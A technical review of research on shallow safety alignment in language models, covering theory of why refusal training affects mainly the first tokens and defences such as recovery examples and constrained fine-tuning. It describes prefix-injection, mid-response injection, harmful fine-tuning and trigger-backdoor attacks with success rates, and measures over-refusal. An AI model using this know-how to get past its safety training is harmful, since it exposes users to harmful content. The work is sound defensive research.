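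### Harmful text the model never writes

Qi and colleagues' explanation is that the training data rarely includes answers that have already begun to help with a harmful request. People writing examples for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model has learned to refuse at once, it almost never writes the later part of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises those later tokens.

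If one in a thousand of a model's answers to a harmful request begins by complying, only about 6% of groups of 64 answers will contain such an answer.

If this explanation is right, training on harmful text should change the later tokens more. DPO provides a partial test, because its rejected answers can be harmful and its loss covers all their tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with a staged version. A reduction of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, so standard DPO did affect the later text.

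This supports the explanation, but the lost probability can go to other wordings of the same harmful content instead of to a refusal.

The explanation is also incomplete, because a model may still comply fairly often early in reinforcement learning, and training could then teach it to stop partway through a response and refuse. To find out whether it does, we need to work out how much signal each position receives.

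### Harm information and the zero-gradient theorem

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives that signal mathematically. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens and assuming that the current model writes the rest. Writing token t changes this expectation by

Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁

This is the token's credit, with harm in place of the score. Before the model draws the token, the average of Δₜ is zero, because hₜ₋₁ already averages over everything that might come next. Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared change:

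Iₜ = E[Δₜ²]

A position has high harm information if the choice of token there often makes a large difference to how harmful the answer is. The harm information of all positions adds up to the variance of harm across the model's answers.

We derive the gradient in four steps. We write sₜ for ∇ log π(yₜ | prefix), which statisticians call the score function. It is unrelated to the grader's score.

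1. By the policy gradient formula, the gradient of expected harm is the average of the answer's harm multiplied by the sum of all the sₜ.
2. The answer's harm equals its average value plus the sum of all the changes Δ. Multiplying out gives products of the form Δᵢsₜ, plus a constant times each sₜ.
3. Given a prefix, sₜ averages zero. This removes the constant terms and every product in which i is earlier than t, since Δᵢ is then already fixed. If i is later than t, Δᵢ itself averages zero whichever token the model wrote at t.
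4. Only the products Δₜsₜ remain. Their average is the covariance between hₜ and sₜ.

The result is

gradient of expected harm = Σₜ E[ Cov(hₜ, sₜ | prefix) ]

Suppose the first k tokens fully determine how harmful the answer will be. After position k, hₜ is then the same for every possible next token, so its covariance with anything is zero and those positions contribute nothing to the gradient. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon.

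The theorem is about the average gradient. Under GRPO, tokens after the decision to refuse still receive the answer's advantage, but if their wording no longer affects the score, their updates cancel out over many samples.

Positions with little harm information get little training signal. Young shows that the squared size of position t's contribution to the gradient is at most Iₜ × F, where Iₜ is the harm information at position t and F is an upper limit on how strongly the weights can influence the next-token distribution.

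### A model with two choices

Consider an answer with two decisions. The model first complies with probability p or refuses. If it complies, it then writes something harmful with probability q or turns back. Harm is 1 if it writes the harmful passage and 0 otherwise, so

I₁ = p(1 − p)q² and I₂ = pq(1 − q)

| Probability of complying | Probability of harm after complying | Harm information, first choice | Harm information, second choice |
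|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0225 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |

In the first row, the second choice carries slightly more information than the first. When compliance becomes a hundred times rarer, both values fall about a hundredfold. An answer that has begun to comply still has an even chance of causing harm, so the second choice matters as much as before once the model reaches it. It contributes little to training because the model rarely begins to comply.

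The example doesn't have to end this way. Suppose each choice has its own parameter, the logit that sets its probability. At the start, the gradients on the two logits are 0.045 and 0.025, so the second logit still changes, but more slowly. If plain gradient descent in small steps reduced the probability of complying from 10% to 0.1%, the probability of harm after complying would fall from 50% to about 2%.

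The second choice stays dangerous if another method makes compliance rare before reinforcement learning begins. Supervised fine-tuning on refusals can do so without training the second choice, because its examples never include that choice. If reinforcement learning then starts with a compliance probability of 0.001, its gradient on the second choice is only 0.00025. Whether training is shallow therefore depends partly on the order in which a developer applies the methods.

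### When the gradient is exactly zero

Young argues that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to standard training objectives when harm has a short horizon, so better optimisation can't fix it. This holds if the opening determines the score, but not if later text could change the score and the model rarely gets that far.

Young's objective is λ times expected harm plus the KL divergence from the base model. Its exact optimum multiplies the probability of each complete answer by e^(−λ × harm), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. In the two-choice example, setting λ = 5 cuts the chance of harm after complying from 50% to 0.7%, however rarely the model complies. The optimum thus makes the second choice safe too, but real training may stop long before reaching it.

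Prefix attacks show which case applies to actual models. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the models completed more than half of the harmful openings but returned to a safe response after many others. Llama 2 7B did so after 77% of the openings that Bach and colleagues supplied. The opening therefore doesn't fully determine whether those models' responses are harmful, and the exact zero in the theorem doesn't apply. Qwen3 8B returned to a safe response after only 4%, so its openings come closer to determining the outcome.

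There is also a mismatch between the theory and the measurement it sets out to explain. For a weak harm penalty, Young shows that the KL divergence at each position is at most of the order of

λ² × Iₜ

Young's average is taken over text the trained model writes itself. Qi and colleagues measured divergence on another model's harmful answers, text that their safety-trained models would almost never have written. A token position can therefore contribute almost nothing to Young's average and still show a large divergence on those answers, or the reverse.

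This equilibrium result also assumes separate parameters for every position. A language model uses the same weights everywhere, so an update that changes the first token can also change the two-hundredth. Young covers this case in an appendix. Later positions can then move away from the base model even if they have no harm information of their own. Young proves that this incidental change is unrelated to harm and predicts that it won't make the model more likely to turn back from a harmful response.

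Llama 3.1 8B roughly fits that prediction, with a late divergence of 0.5 and a 90.1% success rate for long prefix attacks. A proper test would also measure how often the base model switches to refusing after the same openings. The proof still assumes that the response's harmfulness is already determined. If it isn't, training might also teach some refusal at later positions through shared weights, just as a penalty on outputs can affect the reasoning.

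### Moving the decision

If training changes a model mainly where it decides whether to comply, moving that decision should also move the changes. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write, before each reply, an assessment of the user's intent and then an explicit decision to comply or refuse. In one version, the reward depends only on whether that decision matches the known nature of the conversation and whether the model has written some reply, so the reply's wording doesn't affect the score.

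The researchers compared the trained model with the same model before this training, giving both the same instructions. The divergence between them was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. This fits Young's account well, because the decision came later and the peak moved with it. The comparison measures only the effect of the added training, since the starting models had already had ordinary safety training.

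In another run, Ma and colleagues trained the model only on the tokens up to the decision, not on the reply. The model became more robust to attack but also refused more harmless requests. Training on the reply tokens evidently wasn't needed to teach it to refuse.

### What the base model can already continue

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that also covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. A base model tends to continue whatever kind of text it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. Once the first words of a refusal are in place, the model already assigns high probability to the rest, so training on later tokens changes the model little.

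As in reinforcement learning, the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so tokens the model already predicts confidently produce small gradients. Lyu and colleagues assume that, after some point in the training answer, the base model gives each token a probability above 1 − ε. They prove that the gradient from those positions is then at most on the order of √ε, and that it stays small over a limited number of sufficiently small training steps.

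Their own measurements show a weaker pattern. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, in both refusals and harmful answers, but levelled off at around 0.5. A token with probability 0.5 still receives half the maximum gradient. In a refusal of 325 tokens, the length of one example from Qi and colleagues, the combined gradient from the later tokens could easily exceed that from the first few.

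Lyu and colleagues reply that a probability of 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, because many other words would continue the refusal equally well. If so, much of the remaining gradient affects how the model words its refusal rather than whether it refuses. The general idea would then still hold, but the theorem as proved requires near-certainty, so it doesn't cover these models.

Other experiments support the claim that base models can already refuse. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral without safety training refused between 15% and 48% of harmful queries. Ma and colleagues forced the decision "refuse" on a model before training it themselves, and all its replies were safe, although the model had already had ordinary safety training.

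Fine-tuning a safe model on harmful answers undoes its safety training, also mostly by changing the opening tokens. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 such answers and measured the loss at each token position. The loss and its gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, because the model gave the harmful openings low probability but could already predict much of what followed. Six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

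Reinforcement learning on maths problems shows similar signs. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that it left most of the token distributions in Qwen2.5-32B almost unchanged. The large changes were mainly at tokens where the base model had been uncertain, and training there usually favoured tokens the base model already ranked highly. This is indirect evidence for Lyu and colleagues' account, since solving a maths problem involves many uncertain choices spread through the text, while refusing may involve only one.

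*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports a related pattern in a half-billion-parameter model trained to imitate a larger model's safety reasoning. On average, the model's unsafe responses diverged less from the base model than its safe ones did. The unsafe responses may therefore come from base-model behavior that the training didn't replace, although the correlation doesn't prove it.

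For supervised fine-tuning, however, the account explains only part of the KL profile. Confident predictions can explain why training barely changes the later part of a refusal. But Qi and colleagues measured the profile on harmful answers, and the simpler explanation there is that refusal examples don't contain any. For DPO, where the harmful answer is in the data, the two explanations can combine, because the probability of tokens the model predicts confidently is also the hardest to lower at first.

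### Distance from the start

Bach and colleagues propose that a token's position itself matters, apart from what the model has already written and can already predict. They argue that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the weights that produce them receive gradient from many terms of the loss. Later tokens influence fewer predictions and depend on longer contexts, which they say dilutes the gradient.

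They define a measure of this, the size of the gradient from each position's own loss, but report no values for it in the main text. The argument also fits poorly with how these models train. Every position has its own term in the loss and passes through the same number of layers, so the signal from the two-hundredth token doesn't have to travel back through the previous 199 to affect the weights. If position alone weakened learning, the change in ShallowDefend should also have been greatest at the first token of the assessment, but it peaked near the decision.

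Bach and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence by counting the tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. This count fell from about 45 early in the response to about 35 later in harmful contexts, and from about 30 to 25 in harmless ones. They interpret these tokens as signs of incomplete safety training.

That reading is doubtful. Each model's probabilities sum to 1, so training can't make one token more likely without making others less likely. Such tokens therefore appear wherever training changed the model, and the count was highest at the opening, where it changed the model most. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. The comparison also paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the instruction-tuned Llama 3, so some differences may be unrelated to safety.

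Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of position more directly by inserting a short harmful span at a random point in a refusal and letting the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B produced harmful text more than 75% of the time. Position made almost no difference in a Llama 2 model with some further training on plain refusals, where inserting a 25-token span led to harmful text in 76.6% of cases in the middle of a refusal and 75.3% at the start of the answer.

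This also limits what a KL profile can show. A model may have learned to begin with a refusal and continue it for hundreds of tokens but still follow a harmful passage that interrupts the refusal.

### What finer scoring can add

Later tokens can receive a low signal either because the score is already settled when the model reaches them or because the model rarely reaches them. Scoring smaller units can fix the first problem but does little about the second.

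If a strict judge fails every response that begins to comply, even one that turns back before writing anything harmful, the opening alone determines the score. Scoring the second passage separately, with 1 if it is harmful and 0 if the model turns back, would restore the signal there. The table gives the harm information at the second choice in the earlier example, for a model that writes something harmful half the time after it begins to comply.

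| Where training starts | One score, based on actual harm | One score, failing every compliant opening | Separate score for the second passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, with compliance at 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| The prompt, with compliance at 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0 | 0.00025 |
| Just after a compliant opening | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the judge of the whole response already distinguishes responses that turn back to refusing from those that keep complying, scoring smaller units adds no harm information in this example, though it may still reduce noise. Starting just after a compliant opening raises the harm information from 0.00025 to 0.25 without changing the unit being scored.

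Finer scores can even make a model less safe if they give weight to text that is irrelevant to safety. Ma and colleagues spread the reward over every turn of a conversation, although the attacks in their data became harmful only in the last turn. The model became less safe and more willing to comply in general.

Developers can find out which problem they have by taking a set of harmful openings, letting the model continue each one several times and scoring the results:

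- If the continuations clearly differ in harm but the judge gives them all the same score, the judge needs to look at the later passage separately.
- If the scores differ but ordinary training runs almost never contain such openings, the developer needs to change the starting prefixes.
- If nearly all the continuations are harmful, even the right prefixes provide little contrast. At the 96.1% attack success rate of Qwen3 8B, only about 27% of groups of eight continuations would include a safe one. Reinforcement learning would then have few examples of turning back to reward, so the developer may have to supply some.

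## Training safety into later tokens and protecting the first ones

A model that almost never begins to comply with a harmful request gets little training in stopping partway through. Developers can provide that training by adding harmful openings to the training data. They can also accept that safety depends mostly on the first tokens and protect those during later fine-tuning, or move the decision to refuse somewhere harder for attackers to reach.

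### Recovery examples

In a recovery example, a response begins harmfully and then turns to a refusal. Qi and colleagues built each one from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They kept the first k tokens of the harmful answer and added the refusal directly after them, even though the resulting text is incoherent.

They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had ordinary safety training, to minimise the average of

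loss = −α log π(r | x, first k tokens of h) − (1 − α) log π(y′ | x′)

The first term used 256 sets, each containing a request, an answer and a refusal. Half the time k was 0, so the training also covered immediate refusals. Otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100. The second term used ordinary instructions x′ with the answers y′ that the model had given before this training, which discouraged changes in how it handled harmless requests. The weight α was 0.2.

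The loss covers the refusal but not the harmful tokens before it, because otherwise the model would learn to write harmful openings as well as to recover from them. The same precaution applies to honesty. A developer who wants the coding assistant to retract a false "All tests pass" should train it on the retraction and leave the false claim out of the loss.

The table shows attack success rates before and after this training.

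| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Harmful opening of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt (two sets of requests) | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (two sets of requests) | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

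The model's AlpacaEval win rate fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its predictions on the later tokens of harmful answers also moved much further from the base model's.

Half the safety examples were ordinary refusals, so the gains might have come from additional refusal training. To test this, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on plain refusals, and harmful openings of 25 to 100 tokens still succeeded 75% to 84% of the time. The gains therefore came from the harmful openings in the training data.

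The protection extends beyond the trained depth but weakens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) took a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with recovery examples and tested it on harmful openings of 500 tokens. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary model refused in at most 1.3%.

Reinforcement learning could start from the same openings or from flawed stretches of reasoning. If the model never corrected course on its own, training it on examples of recovery could get it to start doing so.

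### Harmful text in the middle of a response

Recovery examples place the harmful text at the start, but it can also appear later. Lyu and colleagues had found that a short harmful span could derail a refusal already under way. Their remedy is to train the model from the position where it is most likely to go wrong:

1. The trainer takes the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and inserts them at 32 random positions in a refusal, dropping the rest of the refusal each time.
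2. At each position, the current model's average log-probability for the next part of the harmful answer gives one score. The highest average log-probability among four short refusals gives another.
3. The trainer picks the position where the first score exceeds the second by the most, and trains the model to write the refusal from there.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further training. Each range runs from the rate for harmful spans of 25 tokens to the rate for spans of 100.

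| Further training | Harmful span inside a refusal | Harmful opening |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% to 85.8% | 75.3% to 84.3% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 18.4% to 34.3% | 3.8% to 20.9% |
| Refusals from the worst position | 2.7% to 5.9% | 6.5% to 21.2% |

Compared with training on openings alone, worst-position training protected much better against attacks in the middle of a response and nearly as well against attacks at the start. But on Gemma 2 9B, harmful openings succeeded in 13.8% to 29.2% of cases after worst-position training, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% after training on openings alone. A developer who expects both kinds of attack should probably train on both kinds of example.

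Longer spans succeeded more often, perhaps because the training spans always had 50 tokens. Lyu and colleagues suggest varying the length. Their main comparison also lacks a model trained from one random position per refusal, so the benefit may come from covering many positions rather than from finding the worst. The search requires the model to score up to 160 short continuations for each example. The main results cover attack success but not over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

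### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes a more direct objective. The developer chooses a set of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry" or the first word of "I cannot", and a collection of harmful prefixes. At every position in those prefixes, the trainer adds a penalty of

μ × γᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − probability that the next token is a recovery token)

where μ sets the strength and γ, at most 1, can make the penalty weaker at later positions. Ordinary training still penalises harm and divergence from the base model.

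Suppose the harmfulness of the answer is already settled at position t, so only the recovery penalty and the KL penalty matter there. Young shows that the best policy then adds a constant, β = μγᵗ⁻¹, to the log-odds of recovering:

new chance of recovering = σ( log [p / (1 − p)] + β )

If the base model's chance p is 1%, its log-odds are about −4.6. A shift of 2 raises them to −2.6, and a shift of 5 raises them to 0.4.

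| Shift in log-odds | Chance of a recovery token | KL divergence at that position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 60% | 2.09 |

The larger shift produces about 27 times as much divergence. A small shift may be enough if the model has several chances to recover. With a 7% chance at each of 20 consecutive tokens, the model would write at least one recovery token 76% of the time, compared with 18% at the base rate. But it could write a lot of harmful text first.

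A discount quickly weakens the protection. With μ = 5 and γ = 0.99, the chance of recovering at position 100 is only about 6%. Without a discount, the total divergence grows with the length of text the developer wants to protect. Recovery also requires a larger shift when the base model almost never recovers on its own. If p is 0.01%, a shift of 5 gives only a 1.5% chance of recovery, and reaching 60% takes a shift of about 9.6.

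Young's argument is theoretical, but Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) happened to test the same operation in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They added 5 to the logits of 50 refusal-related tokens every time Qwen2.5-7B chose its next token, which raises the log-odds of choosing one of them by exactly 5. The attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. When they boosted 50 random tokens instead, it was 35.0%.

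That experiment used only harmful requests, and a model pushed towards words such as "I", "cannot" and "but" might answer harmless requests badly. A recovery token also doesn't guarantee a recovery, since "I" can begin "I will now explain the next step". Training on recovery examples avoids this problem because the model learns from the complete refusal.

### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

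Later fine-tuning can undo these protections, even when the new data are harmless. Qi and colleagues found that recovery training made Llama 2's safety more durable under fine-tuning on harmless data. But Zhang and colleagues found that after just 50 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, their recovery-trained Gemma model refused after 100-token harmful openings 10% of the time, down from 90%.

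If safety depends mainly on the first few tokens, holding those steady should preserve much of it. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss so that each token's usual gradient gets a weight of

2 / (1 + rᵇ)

where r is how many times more probable fine-tuning has made the token, and b sets the strength of the constraint at that position. At the start r is 1, so every weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. They set b to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is 0.48 in first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. Fine-tuning can therefore still change the body of an answer but soon loses its grip on the opening.

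The table shows attack success rates after fine-tuning. Both models started at or below 1.8%.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B, standard | Llama 2 7B, constrained | Gemma 1.1 7B, standard | Gemma 1.1 7B, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of absolute obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
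| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

On the three harmless tasks, the constraint lowered performance by at most 1.6 points, except for Llama 2's maths accuracy, which was 37.4% with the constraint and 41.7% without it. The method suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and controls the loss. It can't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune that model with the standard loss.

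Wang and colleagues retested the constraint on newer models and got much weaker results. They fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, 500 of them harmful. They also introduced PACT, which protects particular tokens wherever they occur instead of protecting particular positions. To choose the tokens, they compared a safety-trained model with its base model on the safety-trained model's own answers to harmful questions, and kept the 50 tokens whose average probability had risen most, including "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide". PACT adds a KL penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions for these tokens close to those of a frozen copy of the safety-trained model.

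| Model and task | Attack success, standard | Attack success, first tokens constrained | Attack success, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, school maths | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news topics | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, school maths | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% |

In these four cases, PACT's task accuracy was above that of standard fine-tuning or less than a point below it. With the constraint on first tokens, Qwen2.5's maths accuracy was 56.0%, no better than before fine-tuning, compared with 81.7% after standard fine-tuning. The two studies also used different data and training settings, so newer models may not explain the whole gap.

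The choice of tokens accounts for less of PACT's success than the paper's title suggests. On the news task, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left attack success at 73.0%. Limiting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered this to 69.0%, and weighting the most important ones more heavily lowered it to 51.5%. Changing the frozen model's input produced the largest drop, to 10.5%.

The frozen model normally reads each training example up to the current token. If its own safety training was shallow, reading a harmful answer makes it less inclined to refuse too, so it is a poor reference for the model in training. PACT has the frozen model read the answer a second time without the user's request and mixes the two predictions.

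### Deciding before the reply

ShallowDefend has the model write an assessment and a decision before each reply. Ma and colleagues tested it on conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. With the reward that checks only the decision, the average share of safe replies across five sets of attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3 8B.

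The format alone raised Llama's score to 66.3%, so most of the gain came from training. The written decision was essential. In a version trained with a judge's reward, removing the decision line but keeping the assessment made the model less safe against human-written attacks than it had been with no defence. Those attacks remained the hardest, and the full Llama model trained on the decision reward replied safely to only 58.5% of them.

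This design protects the decision only when the model writes it. Ma and colleagues found that overwriting the decision could make replies safer or less safe. Someone who controls the start of the model's output could therefore replace the decision with "comply", so the operator has to prevent users from writing that part.

### Asking again partway through

Any-Depth Alignment makes a chat model choose again, during its response, whether to answer or refuse. A short series of markers, the assistant header, comes just before the model's answer. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests right after this header, and Zhang and colleagues found that inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful answer often triggers a refusal.

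In one version of the method, the system pauses at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the response. It inserts the header in the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system stops the response and returns the refusal. If not, it discards the copy and continues the original response. This needs no training, but it works only as well as the model's existing refusals.

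The other version trains a small classifier to read the model's internal activations at the inserted header and stops the response if they indicate harm. On harmful openings of 500 tokens, the first version stopped Gemma 2 9B in 79% to 94% of cases, and the classifier version stopped it in at least 99.7%. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the classifier version still stopped more than 99% of responses with 100-token harmful openings, so the model still represented the harm internally though fine-tuning had weakened its refusals.

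Each classifier check takes about 25 milliseconds, even in long responses, while a separate guard model that rereads the text takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token response. But some harmful text can reach the user before the next check, and the operator needs access to the model's activations. The method also doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the protection disappears if someone runs the model without the checks.

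### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in principle in any order. An attacker who can edit the response may therefore put harmful text around the blanks and have the model complete it. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary safety training was shallow in these models too, where "shallow" refers to the first filling-in steps rather than the first words.

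A2D trains such a model to stop wherever it detects harmful content. The trainer blanks out a random share of the tokens in a harmful answer and teaches the model to fill every blank with the end-of-text marker. For safe answers, the model learns to restore the original words. Some of these safe answers respond to harmful requests, so the request alone isn't a reliable signal to stop.

Training LLaDA-8B-Instruct on random blanks cut the success rate of attacks that supply harmful text around blanks from 82.9% to 1.3%, and of attacks that supply harmful openings from 69.6% to 1.9%. Prompts that disguised the request succeeded more often, 12.3% of the time with one method and 16.7% with another. Training on random blanks seems to solve the problem of starting points more fully than recovery examples do, because it covers every position and nearly every stage of completion.

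In *Where to Start Alignment?*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) protect only part of the response. They found that LLaDA fills in its blanks roughly from left to right, although it can fill them in any order. Optimised prompts could force a chosen phrase at the start of the response in 33% of cases, but at the thirtieth token in only 2%. When the researchers inserted phrases directly, those in the middle were more effective at producing harmful answers than those at the start.

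Their method, MOSA, therefore trains the model to place a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. The reward is

log-probability of a refusal at its best position − log-probability of a harmful phrase at its best position

with a KL penalty to preserve other abilities. Each refusal ends with an end-of-text marker, so an attacker who gets past the opening gains only a short harmful passage. This reasoning assumes an attacker who can send prompts but not edit the response. Someone who can place text around the blanks can reach the middle directly, so a developer who releases model weights has more reason to train on every position, as A2D does.

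### Over-refusal

Teaching a model to refuse in more situations can make it refuse harmless requests too. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that models refused or failed to answer. XSTest and XSB contain prompts that sound harmful but aren't, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The OR-Bench results come from 70 long prompts of the same kind.

| Method and model | Test | Before | After |
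|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples, Gemma 2 9B | XSTest | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| ShallowDefend, Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% |
| ShallowDefend, Llama 3.1 8B | XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% |
| ShallowDefend, Qwen3 8B | XSTest | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| ShallowDefend, Qwen3 8B | XSB | 15.6% | 56.8% |
| A2D, LLaDA | OR-Bench | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| A2D, LLaDA-1.5 | OR-Bench | 54.3% | 45.7% |

These methods don't always increase over-refusal. Recovery examples didn't increase it on Gemma 2, although Zhang and colleagues report that they did on Llama 2. The A2D differences are six prompts in each direction. ShallowDefend causes a large and consistent increase, which adding more harmless conversations to its training data reduced only slightly.

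In Any-Depth Alignment, the classifier stopped 0.4% of responses on XSTest. The model itself still refuses the prompts it refused before, so over-refusal did not fall from 14.0% to 0.4%.

General benchmarks can miss over-refusal. With ShallowDefend, Llama's average on six ability tests barely changed (66.8% compared with 66.3%), but refusals on XSTest doubled. Developers therefore need to test with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, drawn from their users' actual work.

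### Legitimate answers that break off

Recovery training can also make a model stop partway through a good answer. A crime novel, a history of a terrorist attack or a report quoting abusive messages may contain passages that resemble the harmful openings in the training data. If a refusal always followed such passages in training, the model may stop there even though the request is legitimate.

Young warns that refusing partway through a response can be worse than finishing it and providing context. For example, an answer about an accidental overdose might name the dangerous dose and then break off before telling the reader to call for help. Another drawback of A2D is that an end-of-text marker gives the user no explanation, so a report that stops early for safety reasons may look simply short.

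The symptoms are apologies in the middle of harmless answers, sudden changes of subject and answers that end too soon. Checking only the first sentence for a refusal won't reveal them. Developers can count refusal phrases that appear after the first 50 tokens of answers to harmless requests, and compare the lengths of those answers before and after training. To reduce the problem, they can add training examples in which alarming but legitimate text continues normally, paired with harmful examples that use similar words.

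### Protection that covers only the training cases

A model can also learn to recover only from the kinds of harmful text used in training. Training on harmful openings of up to 100 tokens leaves the model vulnerable to openings of 500, and training only on openings leaves it vulnerable to harmful text in the middle of a response. Typically, the attack success rate stays low on the training format but rises when the harmful text is longer, appears elsewhere or has a different style.

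Varying the length, position and source of the harmful text during training should help. The source matters because developers often take all the harmful answers from one model, and the model in training could learn to recognise the source model's style instead of the harm. Developers should keep some lengths, positions and sources out of training, test the model on them, and repeat the test after every later round of fine-tuning.

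## Testing how deep the learned behaviour goes

Safety training can be "deep" in four senses. It can affect tokens far into a response, survive later fine-tuning, depend on many parts of the network rather than a few, or carry over to situations unlike those in training. A model can pass a test for one kind of depth and fail a test for another. For example, Zhang and colleagues' recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B resisted long harmful openings but lost most of that resistance after brief fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

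| Property | Test | Reasonable pass |
|---|---|---|
| Token depth | Supply harmful openings of several lengths, and harmful passages in the middle of a response | Harmful completions stay about as rare as without the supplied text, including at lengths and positions left out of training |
| Persistence | Fine-tune on harmless data, then separately on harmful data, and repeat the safety tests at several checkpoints | The rate of harmful answers stays below a limit set in advance at every checkpoint |
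| Internal spread | Replace the activity of parts of the network, singly and in small groups | No small group of parts controls refusal |
| Carry-over | Test kinds of situation absent from training, including long tasks with tools | Misconduct is about as rare as in familiar situations |

The pass marks are suggestions, and a developer needs enough trials to apply them. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent trials, its true misbehaviour rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so 300 clean trials are still consistent with a rate of about 1%. The table omits the KL profile because it measures how much training changed a model's predictions, not whether the model became safer.

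### After further fine-tuning

If safety depends on only a few directions in the space of weights, it is surprising that fine-tuning on harmless data weakens it, because a random update would barely move the weights in those directions. In a space of n dimensions, a random update has about d/n of its squared length in any given d dimensions. With 1,000 sensitive directions among 7 billion weights, that is one part in 7 million.

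Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that real updates bend towards the sensitive directions even when they start out at right angles to them. A simplified version of the argument has four steps:

1. Close to the original safe model, moving a distance z along a sensitive direction costs about ½λz² in safety, where λ measures how sharply the loss curves. The cost is the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one on safety-related prompts.
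2. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task starts with no movement in that direction.
3. The gradient changes as the weights move, which can produce an acceleration γ towards the sensitive direction. If γ is constant, z is about ½γt² after training for time t.
4. Substituting this into the first step gives a cost of about λγ²t⁴/8.

If damage grows with the fourth power of training time, doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. A divergence of 0.01 after 100 steps would become 0.16 after 200 and 2.56 after 400, if the approximation held that long. Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same fourth power for early training, but only for tasks where the acceleration isn't zero, and they assume that the original model matches its safety objective exactly. A short fine-tuning run with no visible damage is therefore weak evidence that a longer run would also be safe.

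Who controls the fine-tuning can also affect whether safety persists. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to make safety last by starting in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text. After every passage of up to about 100 words, they inserted a small classifier's short verdict on whether the passage was safe. They added an end-of-text marker to each "unsafe" verdict, so the model learned to stop there. Later fine-tuning used the same format. The main model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

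This model resisted harmful openings better than a standard model. It also kept most of its safety after fine-tuning when the provider mixed about 30 of the original fine-tuning examples into the customer's data and started each response with the marker that opens a verdict. With these safeguards, the attack success rate was 0% after fine-tuning on school maths and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. Without them, the rates were 20.75% and 79.5%. The model therefore passes a persistence test if a company offers fine-tuning as a service, but fails if the weights are public.

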